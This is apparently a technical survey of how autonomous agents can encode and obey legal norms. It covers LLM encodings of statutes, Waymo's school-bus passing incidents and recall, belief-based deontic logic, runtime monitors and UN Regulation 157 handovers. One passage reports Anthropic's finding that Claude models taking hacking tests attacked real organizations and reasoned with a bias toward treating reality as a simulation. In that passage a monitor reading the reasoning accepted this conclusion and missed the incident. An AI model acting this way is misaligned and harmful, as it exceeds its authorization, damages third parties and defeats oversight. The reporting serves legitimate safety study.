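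In the second scenario, a gym manager makes up a contract term on the spot that limits the gym's liability for injuries, and cannot prove that the customer negotiated it. Under EU consumer law, a term can be unfair only if the parties did not negotiate it individually. Kimi K2.5 required both that the gym had drafted the term in advance and that it could not prove negotiation, the same mistake of using "and" for "or" as in the school-bus leaflet. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 accepted either condition, which Vernie and Grabmair consider correct.

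The gym case also shows that comparing encodings cannot reveal a mistake they all share. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1 both treated drafting in advance as part of the definition of a non-negotiated term, although the directive gives it only as one case of such a term. If every encoding made a law too strict, as many of the bankruptcy tools did, the comparison would produce no edge cases.

Each model also encoded each provision only once, so some of the disagreement may be the run-to-run variation that Horner and colleagues observed. The researchers gave the models only the provision, without the definitions and court decisions a lawyer would consult. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the encoders and also matched the concepts. Its matchings were consistent when the researchers repeated the task, but it could have made the same mistakes each time.

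Vernie and Grabmair discuss two other studies from 2026. Graus compared models' encodings with a human's and measured the share of input combinations on which they agreed. Graus also found encodings with a similar structure but different outcomes. Nguyen and colleagues had AI agents encode the data protection regulation, with other agents and people checking the results. Most failures came from how the agents had divided the law into concepts, and few from faulty logic. Developers have since released newer versions of several of the models Vernie and Grabmair tested, so the percentages may already be out of date.

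The method also leaves out time. It compares yes-or-no answers about a fixed set of facts, so Vernie and Grabmair chose provisions with a single yes-or-no consequence. Two speeding programs that agreed on whether a driver had broken the limit would count as equivalent, even if one issued a single ticket and the other 500. To compare encodings of a norm that switches on and off, the solver would have to search sequences of events, such as a bus driver's wave followed by a car's hesitation, and compare when each encoding starts and ends the duty.

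## How does an agent tell which situation it is in?

Even if two encodings of the school-bus rule agree on every combination of facts, a car that uses either one can still drive past a loading bus because it has the wrong facts. The logics and languages described so far start from statements such as "the red lights are on". A car has to derive those statements from camera images, and someone has to decide what the statute's words cover.

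### From a camera image to a legal term

Count-as rules make part of this connection. The philosopher John Searle gave them the form "X counts as Y in context C". On a Texas school bus (C), flashing red lights (X) count as the visual signal (Y). A car needs several steps to get from an image to a duty:

1. A camera records an image.
2. An image classifier, a program trained on labeled examples, estimates the chance that the image shows flashing red lights at, say, 97%.
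3. The car's software accepts this as a fact because the estimate exceeds a cut-off.
4. A count-as rule derives "the visual signal is on".
5. The norm yields a duty to stop, if its other conditions hold.

Logic covers only the last two steps. A rule gives its conclusion only once something has established that its conditions hold, and adding rules to define those conditions creates new conditions to establish. An engineer could define "flashing red lights" by wavelength and flashes per minute, but the car would then have to measure both through rain or against a low sun. The classifier ends this regress because it learned from examples instead of applying definitions. It can be wrong, though, and the logic cannot detect the error. The statute doesn't give the cut-off in step 3, so an engineer has to choose it.

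### Vehicles in the park

An agent can perceive its situation perfectly and still not know whether a norm applies. In a 1958 article, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. He later said that legal terms have an "open texture", a phrase he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, meaning that nobody can settle in advance how a term applies to every case that may arise.

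Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied that apparently clear cases can be doubtful too. Suppose residents want to mount a working army truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but banning it seems to miss the point of the rule. If Fuller is right, checking whether a word fits is not enough even in cases that look easy. Hart answered that rules can't guide anyone without a core of settled cases. Most traffic law works that way, since drivers stop at a red light without considering its purpose.

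Open texture is easy to confuse with two other difficulties:

| Difficulty | Example under the school-bus rule | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | A truck hides the bus's lights from an approaching car | A better view |
| Vagueness: a term has borderline cases on a familiar scale | The bus rolls forward half a meter and halts; has it "resumed motion"? | A threshold, such as a minimum distance |
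| Open texture | A future school bus has no driver, and a screen on its side tells waiting cars to go; has "the bus driver" signaled? | A decision by a court or legislature about what the rule should cover |

Better sensors help only when information is missing. If an agent can't see whether the lights are on, it makes sense to estimate a 70% chance that they are, because they are either on or off. In the case of the driverless bus, there is no such hidden fact, so an engineer could at most estimate how a court would rule.

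### Fixing the meaning in advance

In his 2017 study of Dutch traffic law, *On the problem of making autonomous vehicles conform to traffic law*, Henry Prakken discusses open texture, vagueness, exceptions, conflicting rules and the need for common sense. One provision, for example, forbids endangering or obstructing others on the road but does not list which actions count.

The people encoding a rule can decide how to interpret its vague terms before the car drives. Hanif Bhuiyan, Guido Governatori and colleagues encoded traffic rules from Queensland, Australia, in defeasible deontic logic, and their method identifies which expressions need further interpretation before encoding. A duty to keep a "safe" distance might become a duty to keep a two-second gap. A program can check that gap, but on an icy road it would report that a car was complying even when it was too close to stop in time.

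Researchers have also written rules of the road in Logical English, which Robert Kowalski and colleagues developed. It is a restricted form of English that a program can translate into Prolog. A rule might read "a car must stop for a bus if the bus is a school bus and the bus is loading students and it is not the case that the roadways are separate". A lawyer can read this without learning to program and can point out the phrases that need judgment, though someone still has to supply that judgment.

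### Letting a language model decide

People encoding a norm can also leave a term open and have a language model decide it in each case, as Boven and colleagues did for the yes-or-no inputs to their Dutch insolvency program. One routine extracts plain facts, such as dates, from a description of the case. Three others decide whether the debtor acted voluntarily, whether creditors suffered harm, and who knew of it. Each of these three receives the relevant law and, in most tests, similar judgments from a collection of 846. It then outputs its answers with written reasons. The hand-written Catala rules combine the answers into a verdict.

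The researchers tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5 on ten cases. They scored the answers with F1, which penalizes both false and missed "yes" answers and equals 1 when there are none. The models scored 0.82 to 0.89 on voluntariness and 0.75 to 0.86 on harm, but only 0.10 to 0.25 on knowledge. Each model's answers led to the correct verdict in six or seven of the ten cases.

Giving the models earlier judgments changed their reasons without clearly improving their answers. In one case, Gemini and GPT-5.5 cited the same judgment but reached opposite conclusions about harm. In another, Mistral's explanation placed a transaction from 2005 within a year of a bankruptcy in 2009. Catala compared the dates and correctly rejected the legal presumption that depended on them. But all three models found, unlike the court, that nobody had proved the debtor knew of the harm. Catala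 could not check that answer, so the verdict was wrong.

Ten cases are too few to rank the models, and most came from a journal that publishes legally interesting disputes, so they were probably harder than average. For driving, the method would suit questions that engineers can ask beforehand, such as whether a screen can count as a bus driver's signal, because there is no time to search case law while a car is approaching a bus.

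### Waymo's cars and school buses

Waymo's cars also had problems with school buses in more ordinary cases than that of the driverless bus. On September 22, 2025, one of its driverless cars came out of a side street in Atlanta toward the right side of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA, the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and continued down the other side past the extended stop arm. *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* reports that Waymo said the bus was partly blocking a driveway and that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible to the car.

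NHTSA opened an investigation in October. By late November, the Austin school district had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses, at least five of them after November 17, when Waymo said it had updated its software. In an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked whether Waymo would stop operating when students were traveling to and from school, as the district had requested (Topka, 2025).

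NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) defines the conduct under investigation more broadly than the Texas rule does. It covers passing a school bus that is preparing to load or unload, doing so, or finishing, and passing one at any time while its stop arm is out. A car that passed between 8 and 10 seconds in the earlier timeline, with only the amber lights flashing, could fall under this definition without violating the Texas statute. NHTSA also asks Waymo how its cars classify stopped school buses, and when the car or a remote worker may decide that the car can proceed.

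**The December 2025 recall.** Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles and explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars were already stopping or waiting for the school bus. Their software then concluded that they might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved them out of the way. Waymo has not published its rules in logical form, but one can paraphrase the fault in defeasible deontic logic:

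- n3: the car has stopped for the bus, the visual signal is on ⇒O the car does not proceed
- n5: the car is impeding a priority vehicle ⇒O the car proceeds
- n5 > n3

The software wrongly concluded that the car was impeding a priority vehicle, and it ranked getting out of another vehicle's way above waiting for a school bus. The feature that made cars move aside was older, but it caused this behavior only after Waymo changed how the software predicted what others on the road would do, an update that was widespread from mid-September. The remedy changed the ranking so that moving aside no longer took priority over waiting for a school bus. The car now keeps waiting even if the prediction is wrong, provided that the software still recognizes the bus and its signal. Waymo linked 12 citations and no collisions to this behavior.

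Violations continued, and Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, gives a total of 24 in Austin by mid-January, while Education Week (2026) reports 23. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the best-documented case, from January 2026, in its preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

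At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, a school bus was loading students on East Oltorf Street in Austin with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction. The street had a left turn lane but no divider, so the exception for separate roadways did not apply and the car had to stop. It was the first vehicle to stop, and it then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

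The car's software had held it in place and asked a worker about the right facts, but the worker's answer was false. Applied correctly to that answer, the school-bus rule permits the car to go, so a better encoding of the rule would not have helped. But the question combined two conditions, so "no" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Separate questions would have shown which condition the worker had misjudged. NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause of the incident or why the worker gave that answer.

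On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to find out whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents identified in its earlier investigation had occurred after November 17, 2025, by which time every affected car had the new software. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Opening it does not mean that NHTSA has found the remedy inadequate.

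| Incidents | What went wrong, as far as anyone has established | Classification failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, September 2025 | The car could not see the lights or the stop sign, according to Waymo | Yes, through missing information |
| Cases behind the recall | The software wrongly concluded that the car was in the way, and ranked moving above waiting | Only partly; the car was already yielding to the bus |
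| Austin, January 12, 2026 | A remote worker denied that there was a school bus with active signals | Yes, by a person |
| Other cases after the remedy | Unknown; NHTSA is investigating the causes | Unknown |

Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Waymo and the Austin district met in December 2025 to collect data on different light patterns and conditions. This suggests that recognizing the signals may also have been a problem.

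Waymo says its cars now handle school buses better than human drivers do. Its chief safety officer said they have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). A police chief quoted in Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* said the company refused to suspend service at school times because it disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk. In November 2026, Waymo said it had "received no citations since March" (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026).

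The crash figure covers pedestrians in general, so it is weak evidence about school buses. The comparison with human drivers is plausible, since five other vehicles also passed the bus on East Oltorf Street, but one stop is not enough to establish it. Waymo's statement about citations is compatible with NHTSA's finding, because the incidents after the remedy may have happened before April. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* describes one on March 25.

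Other signals to stay stopped can cause similar trouble. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026, partly because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

### Norms that depend on beliefs

The Texas statute applies according to the facts, but a car can act only on what its software takes to be the facts. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, represent both. "Doxastic" means concerned with belief. In their logic, a norm's condition can refer to what an agent believes:

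- B c: the agent believes that c is true.
- B̂ c: the agent considers c possible, meaning that it does not believe c is false.

Let c stand for "a cyclist is to the right of the car" and r for "the car moves right". Then F(r | B c) forbids moving right if the car believes a cyclist is there, while F(r | B̂ c) forbids it if the car cannot rule one out. When the car has no belief either way, only the second norm applies.

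The logic also allows norms to conflict. Each norm has a weight, and the agent chooses the action whose violations have the lowest total weight. Suppose an emergency vehicle is approaching a car from behind. One norm, with weight 1, requires the car to move right. Another, with weight 2, forbids moving right if a cyclist is there. The car knows about the emergency vehicle but not whether there is a cyclist.

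| Decision | Weight violated if there is no cyclist | Weight violated if there is a cyclist | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Do not move right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Engesser and Ciabattoni have the agent compare worst cases, so by its own beliefs the car should not move right. If there is in fact no cyclist, moving right would have been better. They prove that the best choice by the agent's beliefs is also the best by the facts under three conditions:

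- **Decision-soundness:** the agent has at least one possible decision, and every possible decision is consistent with the facts, beliefs and norms in the description.
- **Locality:** the conditions of the norms refer only to the agent's own beliefs. The agent also knows its own mind about which norms exist and whether the things they require or forbid are true, unless it controls these itself.
- **Truthfulness:** everything the agent believes about matters outside its control is true, although it may have no belief about some of them.

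Under these conditions, a program can efficiently translate the choice into weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard optimization problem for which solvers already exist.

One can satisfy locality by rewriting the two norms in terms of the car's beliefs. The car must move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and has ruled out a cyclist, and it must not move right if it has not ruled out a cyclist. If there is no cyclist but the car is unsure, staying put now violates neither norm, so it is the best choice according to both the car's beliefs and the facts. But beliefs and facts agree here because the rewritten norms no longer count staying put as a violation, even though the car is still blocking the emergency vehicle and could safely have moved.

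The school-bus rule could similarly be rewritten as "do not proceed if you cannot rule out an active school bus", where "active" means stopped for students with its signal on. This would have kept the Waymo car on East Oltorf Street waiting for an answer. Once the software accepted the "No", however, the car would have falsely believed that there was no active bus, and the norm would no longer have applied. The truthfulness condition failed, and cautious wording only helps an agent that lacks a belief.

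### How likely must an active bus be before a car should wait?

This logic treats belief as all or nothing. A car must behave the same way whether it considers an active bus barely possible or very likely, so it would never move if it could never rule one out. Engesser and Ciabattoni reject averaging over the possible situations because those situations need not be equally likely. If the car has a usable estimate of each situation's likelihood, it can weight the situations accordingly.

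Let p be the probability that the bus is active, D the cost of waiting when there is no need to, and V the cost of passing an active bus. Assume that the right choice costs nothing. Then:

- Expected cost of waiting: (1 − p) × D
- Expected cost of passing: p × V

Waiting is better when p × V is greater than (1 − p) × D, which gives the threshold:

wait if p > D / (D + V)

Take $500 for V, the minimum fine in Texas, and suppose that a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour. The thresholds then depend on how long the car would wait and how many people it would delay:

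| Needless wait | D | Wait if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds, one person | $0.22 | 0.04% |
| 40 seconds, ten people | $2.22 | 0.44% |
| One hour, one person | $20 | 3.8% |

For a typical bus stop, the car should therefore wait even if the chance that the bus is active is only about 1 in 2,250. The fine doesn't account for the danger to children, and including that danger would lower every threshold.

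The same calculation shows how much a remote worker's answer should count. Suppose that the car's cameras indicate a 60% chance of an active bus, and that remote workers answer "No" for 2% of active buses and 98% of inactive ones. These figures are invented. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the bus is active after a "No" is:

(0.6 × 0.02) / (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.98) ≈ 3%

This is far above 0.04%, so the car should keep waiting despite the "No". For a 40-second delay, the "No" would justify driving on only if workers gave it for fewer than about 1 in 3,400 active buses. But if the vehicle may be parked for an hour, the threshold rises to 3.8%, and the car should go. An engineer could have the car wait about as long as a normal bus stop before acting on a single "No", and check whether the bus moves or its lights go off while it waits.

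The method depends on accurate estimates. If a classifier estimates a 0.01% chance of an active bus when the real chance is 1%, the car will drive on when it should wait. The formula weighs delay against the risk of breaking the law only when the car is unsure whether the duty exists. If p is 1, it recommends waiting however long the delay, because it counts only needless waiting as a loss, so it does not let the car knowingly break the law to save time.

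## What goes wrong when one situation changes into another?

A transition is the interval in which one set of norms stops applying and another starts. Car A goes through three in the timeline. The duty to stop begins at 10 seconds, the ban on proceeding replaces it at 14, and the ban ends at 43, when the bus's lights go off. A car can correctly judge at 20 seconds that the bus is active and still make a mistake at 43. Priority-based logics such as DDL, event-based records such as the event calculus, and monitors that check temporal-logic formulas fail at transitions in different ways.

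### Monitors that can answer "not yet known"

A monitor sees only what has happened so far, and a norm may still be kept or broken later. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024), in *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations*, analyze a version of LTL by Bauer and colleagues that has three verdicts:

- **True:** the formula holds however the record continues.
- **False:** the formula fails however the record continues.
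- **"?":** some continuations satisfy the formula and others do not.

As before, g stands for "the car proceeds" and e for "a termination condition is met". Car A's ban is then ¬g W e, where W is a weak "until", which does not require that e ever happens. From 14 to 42 seconds the verdict is "?", because A could still leave too early. At 43 seconds it becomes true. If A instead creeps forward at 20 seconds, the verdict becomes false at once.

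A monitor's verdicts of true and false are final, so it should give them only when its record is reliable. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, defines the verdicts by what an observer can know. Under this definition, a monitor with a blocked view also returns "?" for something that has already happened.

### Seven failures on the timeline

The table assumes that the priority-based logic starts over each second from that second's facts, and that the temporal-logic monitor checks one stop at a time.

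| Failure | Moment | Priority-based logic | Event-based record | Temporal-logic monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 9 s: the bus has halted with only its amber lights on, and a car passes | No duty | No duty | No violation |
| Clash | 30 s: an ambulance comes up behind A | Neither duty, without a ranking | Both duties | "?" for each norm |
| Rapid switching | 20 s: glare hides the red lights for an instant | The ban disappears, then returns | The ban ends and does not return | True, too early |
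| Duty wrongly carried over | 31 s: the bus driver has waved A on, but A hesitates | The ban returns | No ban, correctly | True, correctly |
| Duty wrongly dropped | 90 s: the bus loads at its next stop | A must stop, correctly | No duty, if A's first stop still blocks new ones | No verdict on the new stop |
| Late discovery | 30 s: A leaves after a wave that reaches the record at 90 s | A violation, withdrawn at 90 s | A violation, withdrawn at 90 s | False, permanently |
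| Unexamined assumption | 10 s: the software has labeled the bus as broken down | No duty | No duty | No violation |

If only the red lights count as the visual signal, all three programs apply the law correctly in the gap, although a student may already be walking toward the bus. But their outputs look the same as those for a driver who complies with an active norm. The monitor in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) returns "satisfied" whenever a norm's activation condition is false. This prevents needless refusals, but the number of "satisfied" verdicts doesn't show how often the norm was in force.

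Software can also create a gap that is not in the law. At 14 seconds, A's stop both ends one duty and starts the ban. If a program stores these effects as two successive steps, a check that runs between them finds no norm in force. Kekatos and colleagues assign a single timestamp to all the changes one action causes. They warn that each extra step would otherwise also stretch the time limits in the norms.

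For the clash, suppose A must pull over for the ambulance by 35 seconds. At 30 seconds, "?" is the right verdict on both norms because the bus's lights might go off at 33. The lights stay on until 43, so by 35 A has violated one norm or the other, and the monitor reports an offense by A instead of a conflict between norms. Checking norms separately can even hide a conflict that is already certain, because two norms can each have the verdict "?" when no possible future satisfies both. Amjad and colleagues explain that the verdict on a combined formula does not always follow from the verdicts on its parts.

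Rapid switching causes the most lasting errors in programs that store past events. The event-based record registers the glare as the lights going off, which ends the ban. When the lights reappear, they trigger at most a new duty to stop. A is already standing still, so no new stop occurs to restart the ban. A could then creep forward, and the record would show no violation as long as A did not reach the bus. The monitor has already given a final verdict and no longer flags anything A does at this stop.

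Discarding past events causes the opposite problem. The priority-based logic doesn't retain the bus driver's wave, so it makes A wait at 31 seconds. The event-based record retains the wave, but if at 90 seconds it also still contains A's first stop, it imposes no duty to stop again.

### When the news arrives late

Banks face the same problem as a monitor that has not yet heard about the wave. A company's ledger records a payment within seconds, but the bank may report it an hour later. Until then, a missing credit can mean that the money is gone or that the bank has not yet sent its report. Sharma (2026), in *When Is a Reconciliation Break Real?*, states when a program may raise an alarm:

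earliest alarm = time of the payment + period allowed for settlement + the bank's longest declared delay

In Sharma's example, a payment settles at time 1000, the allowed period is zero and the bank's delay can reach 75. The program therefore has to wait until 1075 before raising an alarm. An alarm at 1060 would be unjustified even if the money never came, because the credit could still have appeared at 1070.

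Suppose that school buses upload their drivers' signals within 75 seconds. Car A drives off at 30 seconds, and the monitor has no record of a wave from the bus driver. That record could still arrive until 105 seconds, so the monitor should output "?" until then. The event-based record also needs two times for each event, when it happened and when the news arrived. The monitor can then insert a late-reported wave at 30 seconds and withdraw the violation. Annulment can also remove a past violation, but it does so by changing the law, whereas here only the evidence has changed.

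The rule depends on a declared delay that may be wrong. Sharma simulated payments in which delays grew well beyond the declared limits. Four programs raised false alarms for 18.3% to 23.0% of the credits that the bank had settled, but at most 1.01% of their verdicts broke the waiting rule. The rule can show whether a false alarm arose because the program decided too early or the source reported late, but it doesn't prevent false alarms. A common shortcut, ignoring any source that has been silent for a while, broke the rule for 5.42% of payments even in normal traffic. These violations disappeared once the permitted silence was as long as the interval between the bank's reports.

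Some hidden changes never become visible. Bollig describes systems in which an observer cannot see an error directly. In one, a visible sign always follows two steps later. In another, a sign always follows but may take arbitrarily long. In a third, the error never changes what the observer sees. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) shows how to calculate the minimum time before "?" can change to a definite verdict. If that time is infinite, the monitor can stop. Waiting also doesn't help when the doubt comes from open texture, because no late report will settle what a word covers.

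*Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) separately requires that the monitor eventually decide, because a monitor that always answered "?" would never be wrong but would be useless. It also changes "no violation" to "unknown" whenever part of the evidence is missing, so that a lack of data from a broken camera is not treated as evidence of good behavior.

### A starting assumption that nobody re-examines

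Suppose the bus stops at 8 seconds without red lights, and A's software labels it as broken down. At 10 seconds the door opens and the red lights come on, but the software doesn't recheck the label. All three programs then apply their rules correctly to a false fact, so their agreement is no evidence that A may pass. Facts in DDL can't be defeated, so an engineer should enter "the bus has broken down" as the conclusion of a defeasible rule, which the red lights and the open door can defeat.

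This repair works only if the agent weighs the new evidence fairly. Anthropic (2026), in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, describes four incidents in which its Claude models did not. The models were taking tests of hacking skill, and their instructions described a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had left the connection open, and the models broke into the systems of real organizations. Any permission to attack covered only the exercise, but the models acted on it outside. Anthropic has examined three of the incidents closely:

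- Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated despite clear evidence that they were real. In reruns with stronger evidence, it acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It later realized its mistake and stopped, but in most reruns it carried on.
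- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it, and almost never questioned this. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead much less often.

In July 2026 Anthropic attributed the attacks to a mistaken belief that the targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward that belief and that the models were reckless. The reruns support the later conclusion for Mythos 5, because a model that was merely mistaken should have responded to better evidence. They also suggest that Opus 4.7 would have behaved better if it had checked its authorization.

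One of Anthropic's experiments also suggests a fix. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw individual outputs from the incident without the earlier history, they were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. A designer could therefore have a fresh copy reassess the situation at intervals, and that copy should see the evidence but not the agent's account of it. When Anthropic tested a monitor that read Mythos 5's written reasoning, the monitor accepted Mythos 5's conclusion that the environment was simulated, and missed the incident.

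### Separate thresholds and holding times

Noisy signals are simpler to handle. The software can use a higher threshold for switching a fact on than for switching it off, which engineers call hysteresis. Alternatively, it can use a minimum holding time and accept a change only after it has lasted for a set period.

The estimates below are invented. The red lights go off at 43 seconds, as in the timeline.

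| Time (seconds) | Estimated chance that the red lights are on | One cut-off at 0.5 | On at 0.5, off at 0.2 | Off after three readings in a row below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.93 | On | On | On |
| 37 | 0.46 | Off | On | On |
| 38 | 0.58 | On | On | On |
| 39 | 0.42 | Off | On | On |
| 40 | 0.88 | On | On | On |
| 41 | 0.35 | Off | On | On |
| 42 | 0.71 | On | On | On |
| 43 | 0.30 | Off | On | On |
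| 44 | 0.12 | Off | Off | On |
| 45 | 0.05 | Off | Off | Off |

With one threshold, the software changes its output seven times and first releases A six seconds too early. Separate thresholds leave only the real change and detect it one second late, while the holding time detects it two seconds late. Neither delays the start of the duty, because the threshold for switching on is still 0.5. Raising that threshold would reduce false stops, but a car at 50 km/h travels 14 meters for every second of delay. The earlier cost calculation would put both thresholds far lower, but a gap between them would still be useful because of noise.

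A single bad reading of 0.1 would wrongly release A under separate thresholds, as would three readings of 0.45 under a holding time. Requiring three readings in a row below 0.2 guards against both errors but would release A at 46 seconds at the earliest. In fog, the estimate might never fall that low, and A would wait until the bus moved. Holding times also suit lasting states better than brief events. If gestures had to last three seconds, the software would miss a bus driver's one-second wave.

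*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that keep themselves in their lane at up to 130 km/h, sets how long certain conditions must last before the car responds. The car must ask the driver to take over if the driver leaves the seat for more than one second. It must also warn a driver who has not shown at least two signs of being available, such as blinking or moving the head, within the last 30 seconds. If the warning lasts 15 seconds, the car asks the driver to take over.

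### Returning control to a driver

The same regulation combines three further repairs: an interim norm for the doubtful period, a cautious default and an acknowledged handover.

| Time after the car asks the driver to take over | What the regulation requires |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The system gives a visual warning with a sound or vibration, and keeps driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | The warning becomes more urgent and, if the car is moving, includes vibration |
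| 10 seconds at the earliest | If the driver has not taken over, the system starts to bring the car to a standstill with its hazard lights on |
| After the standstill | The system switches off, and the driver cannot reactivate it until the next engine start |

During the interim period, the system may slow the car but must not stop it unless the situation requires stopping. If a severe failure occurs, however, the system may start the final maneuver immediately.

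The driver has to acknowledge the handover. Taking hold of the steering wheel is enough only if the system also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example that they are looking at the road ahead. The driver can also acknowledge the handover by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. The system remains in control until one of these things happens or the car has stopped. The same event therefore ends the system's duty to drive and starts the driver's, with no gap between them. By contrast, a remote worker's one-word answer was enough to release the Waymo car in Austin.

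These rules took effect in January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, a list of the regulation's amendments, includes four later supplements up to 2025, none of them about handover timing.

Each repair has a drawback. A handover takes time, and a driver who grips the wheel and looks ahead may still not understand why the car has requested it. An interim norm adds more transitions. The insurance department's advice to slow down and prepare to stop at yellow lights would fill the gap between 8 and 10 seconds, but the software would also have to detect when those lights start and end. A cautious default needs its own rule, such as "if the red lights may be on, the car waits", because ambiguity blocking does not supply one.

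### Four verdicts instead of three

For some norms, such as "every request eventually receives an answer", a monitor can only ever return "?", because an answer can always still come and a new request can always go unanswered. Bauer and colleagues therefore split "?" into "presumably true" and "presumably false", according to whether the formula would be true or false if the record ended now. Amjad and colleagues point out that this can be arbitrary. If a light is flashing, for example, the presumption about "the light is on again and again, forever" depends only on whether the light was on in the last recorded state.

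Kekatos and colleagues use the same four verdicts with a different meaning. In their system, "presumably" means that a fallible component, such as a text classifier, made the judgment. The verdicts rank from satisfied through presumably satisfied and presumably violated to violated, and when several checks apply to one action, the worst verdict wins. Here is how the three schemes would judge car A's ban:

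| What happens | Three verdicts | Bauer's four | Kekatos's four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s: A waits | "?" | Presumably true | Satisfied |
| 30 s: A leaves; an image classifier reports a wave | True | True | Presumably satisfied |
| 30 s: A leaves; the classifier reports no wave | False | False | Presumably violated |
| 30 s: A leaves; the bus transmits that its driver gave no signal | False | False | Violated |

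Kekatos and colleagues place their monitor between a language-model agent and its tools, where it can block actions before they take effect. The operator chooses whether the monitor passes presumed violations to a person or blocks them like definite ones. When set to block them, the monitor stopped all nine attacks in each of two simulated military settings and blocked none of the nine harmless sequences in each. In a further simulation, four out of five episodes with a blocked action still ended in an outcome that complied with the policy.

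These tests are small. The fallible component was only a list of suspicious words with no known error rate, so "presumably violated" doesn't indicate how likely a violation is. The scheme also covers only norms about the past and the present. To cover duties to do something later, it would need separate labels for "a fallible component judged this" and "this is not over yet".

### When waiting also breaks a norm

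Refusing a doubtful action is cautious only if inaction is harmless. One of the simulated agents plans medical flights under a policy that urgent casualties must be flown out within an hour. At each launch, the formal version checks that the casualty report is less than an hour old. If the monitor delays a flight past the hour because its clearance is doubtful, launching late would violate the norm. Leaving the casualty behind would not, because no norm in the system requires a launch.

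Car A has the same difficulty when the ambulance arrives, because moving and staying may each violate a norm. A verdict of "?" does not help it choose, so the designer still has to supply a ranking or penalties.

Designers can sometimes keep a safe option open by making the system act earlier. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, UN Regulation 157 requires the car to ask the driver to take over while it still has room to stop before the event. At a steady 130 km/h, a car travels 361 meters in the ten seconds before it may start to brake and needs another 163 meters to stop at 4 m/s², so it has to ask at least 524 meters ahead. For an unexpected event, the regulation can only require the car to ask as soon as it detects the event. At 130 km/h, its sensors need a range of only 150 meters, which the car covers in about four seconds, so the system has to deal with a sudden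 obstacle itself.

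## Can planning and learning agents obey norms that switch?

Keeping a safe option open takes planning, because an action that breaks no norm now can make a later violation unavoidable. Engineers usually describe such problems as Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP consists of states, actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. A policy chooses an action in every state. A planner computes a policy from a model of the process, while a reinforcement learning agent finds one by trial and error. Both try to maximize the expected total reward, usually giving later rewards less weight.

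One way to give an agent a norm is to subtract reward when the agent violates it. This works if the current state shows whether the norm applies, but not if that depends on past events the state doesn't record.

### Remembering the wave

Suppose car A's program detects only where the vehicles are and whether the red lights are on. A stops at 14 seconds. The bus driver waves it on at 30, a cyclist briefly holds it up, and the lights go off at 43. A loses one point for every second it waits, and possibly 50 points for setting off.

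| When A loses the 50 points | Leaves at 15 s | Leaves at 31 s | Leaves at 44 s | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −1 | −17 | −30 | 15 s |
| If it sets off while the lights are on | −51 | −67 | −30 | 44 s |
| If it sets off while the ban applies | −51 | −17 | −30 | 31 s |

A learns the law only from the third penalty. But a reward that depends on the current state alone can't express that penalty, because the scene looks the same at 15 and 31 seconds, with A waiting and the lights on.

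The solution is to add the memory of a dynamic normative system to the agent's state, using the automaton described earlier with the states "held" and "released". The agent then learns about pairs of a situation and an automaton state, such as "waiting, lights on, held" and "waiting, lights on, released", and each pair can have its own reward. But the number of pairs grows quickly as norms are added. Ten norms with two automaton states each can multiply the number of states by 1,024.

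A reward machine is an automaton of this kind with rewards attached to its transitions. A restraining bolt, inspired by a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*, starts from a temporal-logic formula, which a program turns into an automaton.

### Punishing violations

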